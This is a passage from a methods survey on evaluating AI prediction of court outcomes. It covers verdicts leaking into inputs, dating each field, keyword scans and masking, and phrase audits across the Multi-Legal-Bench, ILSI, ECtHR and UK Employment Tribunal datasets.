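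The researchers asked models whether the court had granted each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. Four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% when they read the evidence and 50.5% when they read the facts as the court had found them. Always answering "fully" would have been right for 39% of the claims. When the models first predicted the court's findings from the evidence and then used their own predictions, they averaged 48.2%, which closed more than a third of the gap between the first two averages.

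A loss of under four points may understate how much the court's findings give away, because the evidence lists may leak the verdict too. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract those lists from the judgments, and had dropped judgments that described the evidence too vaguely. The lists therefore rest on summaries that the court wrote after deciding what the evidence proved. GPT-4o gained 11 points from the court's findings when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only one point when both sides had, which fits badly with the idea that findings help mainly by settling disputes. In a one-sided case, the open question may be whether the court believed the plaintiff's evidence, which the findings state directly.

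The study also found that the order of evidence can distort a balanced input, because models favoured whichever side's evidence came last. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose everything 18% of the time when the defendant's evidence came last, and 2% of the time when the plaintiff's did. Plaintiffs actually lost everything in 17% of these cases. Anyone who gives a model documents from both sides should run each case in both orders.

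*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of dated documents. It follows 102,721 US civil cases through 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing or order, a model forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using what was on file by then. On cases that began later than its training cases, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one forecast in 20 was that confident.

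A simpler version of their model, which ignored the text and used details such as the area of law, the kinds of parties and the procedural stage, was right 58% of the time. Most of the gain over the fixed answer therefore came from knowing the type of case, which is little evidence of whether a model would decide the case well. Among cases of similar length, forecasts also did not become more certain as the file grew. An early complaint may therefore work nearly as well as a thick file for testing forecasts, although testing decisions still requires the evidence that the court had.

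Medvedeva and McBride consider pending cases the most dependable test. The evaluator collects the documents and records the model's answers before the court rules, so neither the documents nor the model's training data can contain the verdict. But the European Court of Human Rights may take years to decide a communicated case, and by then the model may be obsolete.

If an evaluator stops early and scores only the cases that have finished, those will tend to be easy ones. Lera and colleagues found that cases that lasted longer were already harder to predict at their first filing. An evaluator who begins with 1,000 pending cases and reports on the 300 that end within a year has measured agreement only on quick cases. It is better to choose cases that already have a hearing date and wait until nearly all of them are decided.

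### Cases that never get a verdict

Even when every document is dated correctly, an evaluator can score a model only on cases that somebody decided. If the depot had paid Adair to drop her claim the day before the hearing, her complaint would have tested judgment just as well, but there would be no verdict to compare with the model's answer.

Such cases are common. In the sample that Lera and colleagues collected, 34% of cases settled, 44% ended in a loss for the plaintiff and 22% in a win. Niklaus and colleagues started with about 141,600 Swiss cases whose outcomes they could extract and kept about 85,300. They dropped inadmissible cases, cases with mixed results and cases that the court had written off, for example because the parties had settled. They reasoned sensibly that the facts section doesn't explain why a court wrote off a case, so a model would have no chance of predicting that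 outcome, though the exclusions removed about 40% of the cases they started with.

The remaining cases aren't a random sample of disputes. In Priest and Klein's model, which Lera and colleagues discuss, two sides go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than they would save by settling, which happens most often in close cases. If the model is right, courts decide an unusually large share of hard cases, and an AI's agreement with their verdicts will look lower than it would across all disputes.

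Lera and colleagues found that about a quarter of cases settled when their model's forecast was least uncertain, more than half when uncertainty was low to moderate, and about a third when it was highest. Very clear and very unclear cases seem more likely to reach a court decision than those in between. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because settlement is one of the outcomes to which the model assigns probability. An evaluator can't assume that selection always makes a test harder or always makes it easier.

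Suppose 34 of 100 disputes settle, and a model agrees with the court on 75% of the other 66. If the court had decided all 100, the model's agreement could have been anywhere between about 50% and 84%, depending on the 34 that settled. The extremes are unlikely, but the verdicts provide no evidence of where in that range the true figure lies.

A test built on appeal rulings also leaves out the many cases that people could have appealed but didn't, because of the expense or because a lawyer told them they would lose. Communicated cases have a similar limit. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that JURI SAYS, a public website that forecasts human rights rulings, was trained only on communicated cases and may not be able to predict every outcome of the court.

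If settled disputes matter for the claim, the evaluator can ask lawyers to decide a sample of them from the same documents the model receives. The lawyers' answers would show whether agreement is very different in these disputes, although they aren't court verdicts. Otherwise, the evaluator should limit the claim to decided cases and report how many cases dropped out at each step.

### Dating every field

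For each case, a dataset usually combines text with categories, sums of money, names and summaries from different sources. An evaluator can check them all in the same way.

1. Choose the moment at which the model has to answer, and apply the same rule to every case. For a tool that advises people on whether to sue, this is the day before they file. For a comparison with the tribunal, it is the end of the hearing.
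2. List everything the model will receive, including headings, file names and case categories.
3. For each field, record when somebody wrote the version in the dataset. The date of the events doesn't matter. A sentence about 3 March in a judgment from December dates from December. Medvedeva and McBride mention a study of construction disputes that used the value of the claim without making clear whether this was the sum the claimant had asked for or the sum that emerged during the proceedings.
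4. Give every summary or calculated figure the date of the latest material that went into it. When Lera and colleagues used the past record of a judge or law firm, they counted only cases that had ended before the new case began.
5. Remove whatever is later than the chosen moment, and whatever has no date. Lera and colleagues excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on the same day or afterwards. Spangher and colleagues, for some of their tribunal cases, had a program check that every document was older than the decision and log each violation.
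6. Mark any field that contains an official's earlier opinion. Lera and colleagues deliberately kept rulings on earlier motions, because a lawyer making a forecast would use them. In a study of complaints against US lawyers that Medvedeva and colleagues describe, models predicted whether the bar association would investigate with an F1 of at most 0.52 from the text of the complaint. They reached 0.70 once they also had the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. Such fields are fair in a forecast. In a test of how the model itself would decide, they let it borrow somebody else's judgment.
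7. Read a sample of the finished inputs beside the original documents, since a date in a database can be wrong and a summary can contain invented facts.

In Adair's case, the complaint came on 2 April, the one-day hearing on 10 November and the judgment on 2 December. Under the procedure, the model has to answer at the end of the hearing.

| Field | Source in the dataset | Date | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
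| Adair's account | Complaint | 2 April | Keep |
| Manager's account | Witness statement | 6 October | Keep |
| Reason for the dismissal | Judgment | 2 December | Take the depot's stated reason from its reply to the complaint |
| Sum at stake | Judgment | 2 December | Take the sum from the complaint |
| Judge's record in similar claims | All rulings to date | This year | Recalculate from cases that ended before 2 April |
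| Summary of the case | Language model that read the whole file | 2 December | Write a new one from documents dated up to 10 November |

A field can predate the decision and still be a shortcut. In one group of cases, Spangher and colleagues found that plaintiffs without a lawyer won 3.9% of the time, while the others won 14%. A model could often infer from the facts whether a plaintiff had a lawyer, even after the researchers had deleted the phrase stating it. Although that information existed long before the verdict, a model that relies on it has learned which plaintiffs tend to lose rather than which ones should. The researchers therefore dropped those cases.

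## Finding answers printed in the input with keyword scans and masking

An evaluator who is given an existing dataset of judgments often can't replace them with earlier documents, and even an input carefully selected by date may contain a heading that states the result. A keyword scan, a short program that searches the input for the label names, can find these printed answers without a model. Masking the names then shows how much each model relied on them.

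### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator deletes the last paragraph from each of 1,000 tribunal judgments like the one in Adair's case. The models have to predict whether each claimant won or lost, and 600 lost.

1. Compute the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the commonest label. Here it is 60%.
2. Scan each input for words that name a result, and take the result they name as the answer. Where the scan finds nothing, give the commonest label. The scan has to read exactly what the model will read, after any shortening and with all headings and metadata. If it scores well above 60%, some inputs print the answer.
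3. Replace those words, in all their grammatical forms, with a neutral token. Use the same token for wins and losses, or the token itself becomes a clue.
4. Scan the masked text. The score should fall to about 60%. A higher score means that the masking missed some names. A lower score means that the scan still finds some, but that they mislead it more often than they help.
5. Give several models both versions of every case.
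6. Compare each model's two sets of answers with a paired test.

The labels "win" and "loss" may be poor search words, because a tribunal is more likely to write that a claim "succeeds" or is "struck out". In unfair dismissal cases, "dismissed" appears in nearly every input, whoever won, because the employer dismissed the claimant. Scanning for it would mark almost every claim as a loss, and masking it would hide what the case is about. "Dismisses the claim" is a safer search term.

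For the last step, McNemar's test counts only the items the model got right in one version and wrong in the other, since the rest can't show a difference. It gives the probability that flipping a fair coin for each of those items would split them at least as unevenly.

An evaluator who runs many such tests will get some low probabilities by luck. The Holm correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5% by sorting the probabilities from lowest to highest and setting the strictest limit for the lowest. With 54 tests, the lowest must be under 0.05/54, the next under 0.05/53, and so on until one fails.

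The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, compares nine models in its example and corrects for all 36 pairs, although it highlights only eight of them. McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, which isn't true if several claims come from one judgment. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) sets out a method that allows for items grouped in this way.

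### Five court registries and nine models

The fullest example of this procedure is Multi-Legal-Bench, for which Ovcharov took the decisions and labels from the official registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Depending on the task, models had to identify the type of court, the form of the document, the type of case, the subject area or the outcome. Twelve combinations of task and country had more than one label in the sample. The models usually read the first 6,000 characters of a decision, and the scan covered the first 1,500.

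The scan beat the majority baseline in six of the 12 combinations. In those six, Ovcharov masked the label names, including inflected forms such as the Polish "wyrok", "wyroku" and "wyrokiem". The masking removed an average of six to ten words per document. Nine models then answered the same questions about the masked documents.

| Task | Majority baseline | Scan, original text | Scan, masked text | Median change for the models (points) | Largest drop (points) | Models with a significant drop |
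|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50% | 96% | 51% | −15.6 | 47.5 | 6 of 9 |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 33% | −1.1 | 6.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Polish document form | 33% | 66% | 33% | −8.3 | 11.6 | 6 of 9 |
| Czech document form | 50% | 56% | 46% | −15.5 | 26.0 | 8 of 9 |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 25% | −14.8 | 27.2 | 8 of 9 |
| French document form | 21% | 45% | 17% | −13.9 | 30.1 | 7 of 9 |

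Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 pairs of model and task, after a Holm correction across all 54. The largest drop was on the Dutch task, where models had to tell a court's ruling from an advisory opinion. Without the names of the two kinds of document, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model's kappa fell from nearly 1 to about 0.05.

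After masking, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original level on five tasks and fell 4.2 points on the Czech one. An evaluator who tested only Sonnet 5 would have concluded that the printed labels were harmless, and one who tested only Qwen3 32B would have thought the Dutch task was worthless. Ovcharov therefore recommends publishing the majority baseline, the scan's score and the masked scores of more than one model for every task.

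Whether a drop is significant depends on its size and on how consistently the answers changed in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, lost 5.6 points on the Polish task, which was not significant after the correction, while Sonnet 5's loss of 4.2 points on the Czech task was. Haiku's uncorrected p-value of 0.010 implies that roughly 450 of its 996 answers switched between right and wrong, for a net loss of 56. Fewer than 70 of Sonnet's 666 answers can have switched, for a net loss of 28, so its changes were much more consistent.

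### An answer that a model could use, and one that it did use

A successful keyword scan proves that a model could have copied the answer from the input, but not that it did. On French court types, the scan scored 84%, yet masking the names lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points. Most models could evidently recognise the court from the rest of the text.

The Polish task shows how easily an evaluator can misread the scan. It had three equally common labels: an order, a judgment, and a judgment with reasons. Both kinds of judgment are headed "wyrok", so a scan can score about 67% by getting the orders and plain judgments right and missing every judgment with reasons. The models scored between 67% and 74%. After masking, the scan fell to 33%, while the models still scored between 57% and 71%. They could tell orders from judgments without the heading but had trouble telling the two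 kinds of judgment apart. In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov had taken the models' scores before masking to mean that they were just looking up the heading.

A clear drop in score after masking is good evidence that a model relied on the printed answer. If the score doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the model ignored the answer, since Sonnet 5, for example, may well have used the headings when they were there and other clues when they weren't. Its results show that it didn't need the label names, so they can't have been the only source of its score.

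Masking can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the answer. Ovcharov's scoring program read only the first line of each reply, and with the label names masked, Haiku more often wrote a paragraph instead of the one word the prompt asked for. On the Lithuanian task, the number of such replies rose from 89 to 226 out of 997, so part of Haiku's 18.7-point loss came from the format of its replies. An evaluator can estimate the effect of gaps in the text by masking the same number of unrelated words in a third version of each document. If the score falls there too, the gaps are causing some of the loss.

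### Masking changed the leader

Printed answers help weak models more than strong ones, since a strong model may not need them. On the Dutch documents, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.6 points before masking and 47.6 points after. The gap also grew from 25.7 to 45.4 points on Lithuanian case types, and it widened on the other four tasks.

Ovcharov counted a model as the leader on a task only if it significantly beat each of the other eight. Two of the 12 tasks had a leader with the original text, and both had a different leader after masking.

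| Task and model | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| French document form: Qwen3 235B | **77.5%** | 65.7% |
| French document form: Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.2% | **74.5%** |
| Lithuanian case type: Mistral Large 3 | **98.6%** | 88.6% |
| Lithuanian case type: Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.8% | **95.7%** |

Someone choosing a model for documents without printed labels would have made the wrong choice on both tasks. These results don't show that Sonnet 5 is the best of the nine models in general, because no model led on any of the six tasks where the scan found nothing. The study also included no models from OpenAI or Google.

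### Where the scan found nothing

Ovcharov treats those six tasks as free of printed answers, but the scan may have searched for the wrong words. The prompts for all six offered English labels such as "appeal", "labor" and "granted", while the documents were in French, Dutch, Polish or Lithuanian. Ovcharov says the scan searched for the names of the offered labels. If it used the English names, it could hardly have found any printed answers.

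The results fit this explanation. The scan beat the majority baseline on all five tasks whose labels were in the language of the documents, but on only one of the seven with English labels. That one was Lithuanian case type, where the English label "civil" is also the beginning of "civilinė", the Lithuanian word for civil. A scan that recognised only the civil cases and otherwise gave its default answer would score about 50%, and Ovcharov's scored 49%.

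This matters most for the Dutch task of naming the type of procedure. The scan found no printed answers for this task, but the models scored between 82% and 97%. Ovcharov takes it as an example of a task that is easy without a leak. Dutch procedure names printed in the text would explain the scores equally well, and a second scan with Dutch search words could show which explanation is right.

French outcome prediction was the only task that asked for a court's decision. The models read the facts section with the ruling removed and chose among seven outcomes. The scan scored 32%, the same as the majority baseline, and the nine models scored between 27% and 44%. The low scores are evidence that the answer wasn't printed in the input, since models that read French would have found it. The task was hard partly because 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower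 courts applied the law and doesn't reconsider the facts. The facts sections were also short, with a median length of 825 characters.

Multi-Legal-Bench therefore can't be used to estimate how much a printed answer adds to agreement on contested verdicts. In the six tasks with a known leak, the model only identifies the type of document or case, and the gain from a printed answer depends on how well the model would have done without it. A printed answer added almost nothing for most models on French court types, but it could have added more than 50 points on French outcomes, where the best model reached 44%.

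### What masking leaves behind, and other sources of error

Masking the names of the labels doesn't remove everything that gives them away. Every Dutch advisory opinion in the sample came from the office of the Procurator General, and the office's name remained in the metadata. According to Ovcharov, the models that still did well after masking used that name. Sonnet 5's 99.9% on the masked Dutch documents therefore doesn't show that it understood the difference between a ruling and an opinion. In Adair's case, an order for the depot to pay compensation would reveal a win without using the word, and a scan for result words would miss "failed to establish".

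Some clues come from the way a dataset was collected. Every Lithuanian document originally had a header from the court's web portal listing the case type and subject area. Removing it lowered the scan's score on case types from 75% to 49%. Deleting the header was better than masking it because it wasn't part of the decision.

The scoring program can also contain errors. Ovcharov's earlier release compared the models' answers with a list of labels that had no accents. A model that correctly answered "usnesení", the Czech term for a procedural order, got no credit because the list contained "usneseni". Five of the seven models then in the study used the correct Czech accents. After the correction, scores on Czech document form rose from a range of 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%, and Ovcharov withdrew a claim that one model led the task.

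Labels can cause the same problem. In the French task on document form, the registry had filed 165 of the 787 documents under "other", and no model got more than 2.4% of them right. In substance, 112 of these were ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation, and the models mostly classified them that way. Without the 165 documents, accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 98.1%. Before interpreting a low score, an evaluator should read a sample of the answers marked wrong, starting with items that every model missed.

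### Statute numbers

Printed answers also appear in datasets that test whether a model can work out which laws apply to a case. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) found them in two widely used datasets, ILSI and ECtHR_B. In ILSI, the model must predict the relevant sections of the Indian Penal Code. In ECtHR_B, it must predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant says a state has violated. One ILSI case description lists 498A, 506B and 324 as the sections under which the police registered an offence. The correct answer is 406, 498A and 324, so a model can copy two of the three. One ECtHR_B example also prints two of its three correct articles.

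The section numbers got into ILSI because of how Paul, Goyal and Ghosh built the dataset in *LeSICiN* (2021). They collected about 100,000 Indian court documents, used a classifier to extract the facts, and labeled each document with whichever of the 100 most frequently cited sections it mentioned. The classifier had an F1 of 0.839 on facts, but even a perfect one would have kept many of the numbers, since the charge is often one of the facts. They also masked named entities to reduce demographic bias, but this did not remove the section numbers.

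Some of these numbers don't count as leakage under the definition used here, because the police wrote them down before any court ruled. Whether a model may be given them depends on what the test is meant to show. A lawyer who takes on a case after the police have registered it will know the sections, but a test of whether a model can help an officer decide what to register has to remove them, because the officer won't know them yet.

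Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a fixed character. They argue that people write section numbers in too many ways for a targeted search to catch them all, and that dates and sums of money rarely matter for choosing a statute. Their method removes every section number written in digits, but it also removes evidence. In one of their own examples, a man shared a cell of 8.7 square metres with five others, and the size of the cell bears on whether his detention was degrading. In Adair's complaint, the method would delete the dates on which she reported the brakes and lost her job, and the gap of only 11 days between them is some of her best evidence.

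Masking can also leave a question that no one could answer. In another ILSI case, a man was suing for unpaid wages and a pension after his arrest on a criminal charge. The labels are the sections under which the police had arrested him, including the one for murder. A model can copy the section numbers if they are left in the text, but once they are masked, nothing in the excerpt that Pawar and colleagues print suggests a murder. An evaluator should drop such an item, since neither version tests legal judgment.

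Their results also don't show how much the numbers had raised scores. They masked the text for their own models but couldn't tell whether earlier researchers had done the same. Their main model reached a macro-F1 of 0.355 on ILSI, and the best earlier model reached 0.389. The earlier model may be better, or its input may have contained the answers. Running it on the masked text would distinguish between these explanations.

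A more precise remedy replaces only the references that give away the label with placeholders that show what kind of thing was there. In *SG-LegalCite*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of finding the precedents that Singapore judges cite. One experiment used separate placeholders for case names, citations, judges' names and years. The first set of search patterns left identifying references in about 13% of the texts, partly because it missed names such as "R v S" and "de Dampierre". After four rounds of checks and corrections, identifying references remained in about 50 of 100,890 texts.

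The same approach would let an evaluator mask "section 498A" and keep "3 March". However, the final count of 50 comes from a search with 18 patterns, so it leaves out any reference written in a form those patterns don't cover. The evaluator should also read some of the masked texts and rerun the models with every number masked. If the scores are similar under both kinds of masking, a missed section number is unlikely to have made much difference. If masking every number lowers the score further, the evaluator has to look at individual cases to see whether the extra masking removed evidence or a leaked answer.

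## Finding answers implied by the wording

Somebody has to read the text to find answers implied by the wording. Adding "failed to establish" to a keyword scan helps only a little, because what the phrase reveals depends on the rest of the sentence. "The claimant failed to establish that the conversation took place" suggests that Adair lost, whereas "the respondent failed to establish a fair reason for the dismissal" suggests that she won. "The claimant failed to record her hours correctly" reveals nothing about the outcome, because the depot was already saying so when it dismissed her.

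### From marked items to three experiments

Watson and colleagues used a procedure on employment claims that would suit most datasets of written cases.

1. At least two people read every test item exactly as the model will receive it, and mark the items that give away the verdict.
2. The evaluator splits the test set into a leaky subset and a clean subset, and scores each model on both.
3. Somebody lists the phrases that seem to give verdicts away.
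4. The evaluator trains a model on the listed phrases and nothing else.
5. A model trained on the full text answers the test items with the listed phrases removed.
6. The evaluator removes the phrases from the training items as well, and trains a new model.

A higher score on the leaky subset suggests that a model exploits the leaks, but leaky items may also be easier for other reasons. For example, if a claimant sued two years late, the summary may well mention that the tribunal rejected the claim, but most readers would have guessed that from the dates. The three experiments avoid this problem because they use the same test items each time.

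| Experiment | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the phrases alone | The phrases contain enough information to predict many verdicts | That a model with the full text uses them, or that they are leaks and not fair evidence |
| Remove the phrases at test time | A model trained on the full text relied on them | How well a model could do if it had learned to manage without them |
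| Remove the phrases before training | How well a model can predict from the remaining text | That the remaining text is free of leaks |

The last two experiments can give quite different results. A simple classifier learns a fixed weight for each phrase. If it gave "claimant failed to" a large weight and the phrase then disappears from the test items, it has to rely on the smaller weights it gave to everything else. A classifier trained without the phrase would have learned to give the other words more weight.

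When an evaluator uses a ready-made language model without training it on the dataset, only removal at test time works directly. Instead of the other two experiments, the evaluator can show the model only the listed phrases, or ask someone who doesn't know the verdict to rewrite each case in neutral words.

### Marking how much an item reveals

People find it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about wording that only hints at a verdict. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 instead. The paper studies tests in which a model forecasts past events from old web pages, some of which contain later news, but its scale also fits court cases.

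| Score | What the later information does | Example from a summary of Adair's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or there is none | "On 14 March the respondent dismissed her" |
| 1 | Concerns the case but doesn't help | "The tribunal gave its judgment on 2 December" |
| 2 | Gives a weak hint | "The manager gave a clear account" |
| 3 | Gives a strong hint, or settles part of the question | "She failed to establish that the conversation took place" |
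| 4 | Gives the answer | "The claim fails" |

An omission scores at most 3, however suggestive it is. This rule would apply to the tribunal's omission of the two colleagues from Adair's case.

Two people scored 134 web pages and settled their differences by discussion. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, matched their agreed score 76.1% of the time, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85, so most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores. This agreement is good enough for a model to do a first pass over a large dataset.

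The same model then forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions. El Lahib and colleagues measured its forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.129 with pages that gave the answer. Adding pages with strong hints improved the score to 0.108. The hints therefore helped even when the model already had the answer, so an evaluator who deletes only the printed answers will leave useful information behind. One weakness is that gpt-oss-120b both scored the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way twice.

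El Lahib and colleagues told the scoring model the correct answers, while the annotators who marked the employment claims didn't know who had won. Knowing the verdict makes a subtle leak easier to spot, but it can also make ordinary evidence look like a leak. It is probably best for annotators to mark the items without the verdicts, and to see them only when rechecking doubtful items.

### What happened with 33,158 employment claims

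Watson and colleagues took 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments. For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 words. Language models had written both from the judgments, with instructions meant to keep outcomes out of the summaries. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. No judgment contributed claims to both sets.

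Some outcomes leaked into the claims despite the instructions. At least one of two annotators marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as leaky. The annotators were the law PhD students who also predicted the outcomes. Their guidance allowed about a minute and a half per claim for the whole job, or 28 hours each.

All but one of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception, which counted single words, scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims. Watson and colleagues explain that single words can't capture a phrase such as "judgment for claimant". That is probably only part of the reason, because "succeeds" is a single word and reveals the verdict just as clearly.

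The paper describes the leaky subset as covering both explicit and implicit leaks, but annotators were told to choose "none" if the text didn't explicitly state the outcome. An annotator who followed that guidance would have put the tribunal's account of Adair's case in the clean subset, even though the phrase "failed to establish" implies the outcome. The clean subset may therefore contain many implied answers, and the difference in results between the two subsets may mostly reflect explicit ones.

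The best-performing classifier used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a language model, whether each phrase plausibly disclosed the verdict, without giving it the actual verdicts or the classifier's weights. It picked out 200 phrases, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The classifier had given many of them unusually large weights.

| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
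|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 phrases | Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| Full | Without the 200 phrases | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 phrases | Without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |

The two experts who predicted outcomes from the same summaries and descriptions scored about 51, so a classifier that had only the 200 phrases beat them. But the classifier had an advantage because it could learn from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind of claim succeeds. DeepSeek scored 47 with no labelled examples and 54 with five.

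### Whether an audit makes judgments usable

Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leaks when they can but also extract genuine legal signal without them. On this view, researchers may use judgments as long as they check them for leaks, remove any they find and report how the score changes. Co-author Steffek (2026) makes a stronger claim in the conference slides *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, concluding that shortcut learning can be remedied.

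Medvedeva and McBride, whose survey found so few papers with suitable data, take a stricter view. They hold that deleting phrases from a judgment doesn't turn categorisation into forecasting. Watson and colleagues agree that documents from before the decision would be better, but point out that researchers can rarely get them for UK tribunals.

The disagreement is about how to interpret the score of 61.62. The classifier predicts outcomes fairly well without leaks if the remaining text contains only what a reader could have known before the ruling, but if that text still reflects the ruling, the score shows only that the classifier found other leaks.

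The scores alone can't settle this. Always answering "loss" gives a macro-F1 of about 22. A classifier given only the 200 phrases scores 34 points higher, but adding the phrases to the rest of the text raises the score by less than one point. Nearly everything useful in the phrases must therefore also appear elsewhere in the summaries and descriptions. If an evaluator deleted "failed to establish" from Adair's case, the sentence saying that the manager gave "a clear and consistent account of his reasons" would remain. A retrained model would learn to use that sentence instead, and its score would barely change.

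### A shortcut that another one replaced

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell from the facts section of a decision whether the court had found a violation, but the section's paragraph numbers were a clue to the answer. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, and decisions on inadmissible cases have a different layout from full judgments. Full judgments begin with a section on procedure, so the paragraph numbers in their facts sections start higher. The first paragraph number averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others.

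The model had a macro-F1 of 81.23. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, the score fell to 51.16, about what guessing would give. When they removed the numbers before training as well, the score rose to 82.67. By Watson and colleagues' reasoning, the retrained model had recovered a genuine legal signal.

But the facts sections of inadmissible cases also opened with a standard sentence about the applicant's nationality and lawyer. The word "represented" appeared in 68% of the "no violation" cases and 17% of the violation cases. When Santosh and colleagues added that word to the facts of a violation case, trained models changed their answer. The retrained model could use this wording as another shortcut, so its high score was not evidence that it was using the law.

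The researchers found the word using a different method than for the employment claims. They trained a small decision tree to predict the result from single words, removed the words it used, and repeated this several times with a new tree. A human rights lawyer then sorted the removed words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. For this task, the irrelevant words included "represented", "national", "practising" and "lawyer". None of these sounds like a result, so someone checking a list for phrases that disclose the outcome would almost certainly miss them.

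Spangher and colleagues had a similar experience with US cases. A language model found no remaining leaks in the extracted facts, but a check of word frequencies did, including language about settlements and standard wording from plaintiffs' requests to the court. Someone who reads one case at a time can't tell that a harmless-looking sentence appears mostly in cases with one result. Word frequencies can also show that a suspicious phrase is harmless. A stock phrase about sending cases back appeared in 96% of the won cases and 96% of the lost ones, so it could hardly help a model tell them apart.

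Statistical methods also have limits. When Santosh and colleagues tried theirs on predicting which rights an applicant had invoked, removing the predictive words made little difference even after several rounds, because the model could use other words on the same topic. In the violation task, they also trained a model to ignore the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the country concerned. Its macro-F1 was still 81.53, mostly because of things the lawyer did not consider important. In a sample of 25 test cases, 34.5% of the paragraphs it relied on most were ones the lawyer had chosen as relevant, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs picked at random.

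### How reliable the list of 200 phrases is

A law professor and a law PhD candidate both checked the same 30 phrases from the employment study. DeepSeek had listed 20 of them as leaks, and the other ten came from the 4,800 it had classified as harmless. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the sample. The PhD candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67% and the professor on 53%. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have agreed with DeepSeek on 67%, because two-thirds of the sample came from its list. The professor's 53% means he or she accepted between six and 16 of the 20 listed phrases as leaks.

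Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, not a perfect one. That is a fair defence of the experiment that removed phrases at test time, because even an imperfect list can show that the classifier relied on leaks. It doesn't help much with the retrained score, which depends on what the list missed. The reviewers checked only ten of the 4,800 unlisted phrases, so each represents 480, and if even one was really a leak, the list could be missing hundreds.

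The list may also include phrases that aren't leaks. The classifier treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a strong sign of a win, and Steffek gives it as an example of a shortcut. But section 13 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* is headed "Right not to suffer unauthorised deductions", and a worker with unpaid wages could use the phrase in a complaint before any ruling. The phrase names the type of claim when it appears in the description of a claim, but in a summary of the facts, "the employer made an unauthorised deduction from her wages" may report the tribunal's finding and so leak the outcome.

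If wage claims succeed more often than most, a classifier can score much better by using such names, and part of the 56.07 score does not come from leakage. The expert who labelled the test claims also sorted them into six categories, such as discrimination and money owed, so an evaluator could check this by predicting the most common outcome in each category and comparing the resulting score with 56.07. Applying the list only to the summaries of the facts would also help.

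Missed leaks make the retrained score seem less affected by leakage than it is, while harmless phrases on the list make the score from the phrases alone overstate leakage. Neither fault undermines the finding that a quarter of the test claims contained visible leaks. The score of 61.62 is best treated as an upper limit on what the model can do without the leak, which is how Ovcharov treats accuracy that survives masking.

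### Reading a small drop

Removing the phrases at test time lowered the classifier's macro-F1 by only 1.42 points, but this result may be too uncertain to show that leaks hardly matter. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, only about 130 of its claims are "other", and changing the answers on half a dozen of those could move the macro-F1 by about a point. Watson and colleagues also didn't remove 200 unsuspected phrases as a control, so some of the drop may come from the gaps left in the text.

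A small drop in accuracy can also hide large changes that cancel out. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) masked the names in factual claims and asked a model whether each claim was true. The model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points, to 67.8%. But it answered "false" more often, so it got more of the false claims right and more of the true ones wrong. Because 68% of the claims were false, the two changes nearly cancelled, and the model was no more accurate than a program that always answers "false". An evaluator who removes phrases should therefore report the effect on each label separately.

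The drop also depends on the model. Spangher and colleagues deleted the cases in which a language model had invented the facts and measured AUC again. It fell from 0.740 to 0.719 for a model based on word frequencies, but only from 0.784 to 0.782 for a fine-tuned language model. All three experiments on the employment claims used the classifier based on three-word phrases, so they don't measure how much DeepSeek, or any current language model, gained from the same leaks.

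### Models that had the court's reasoning and still got it wrong

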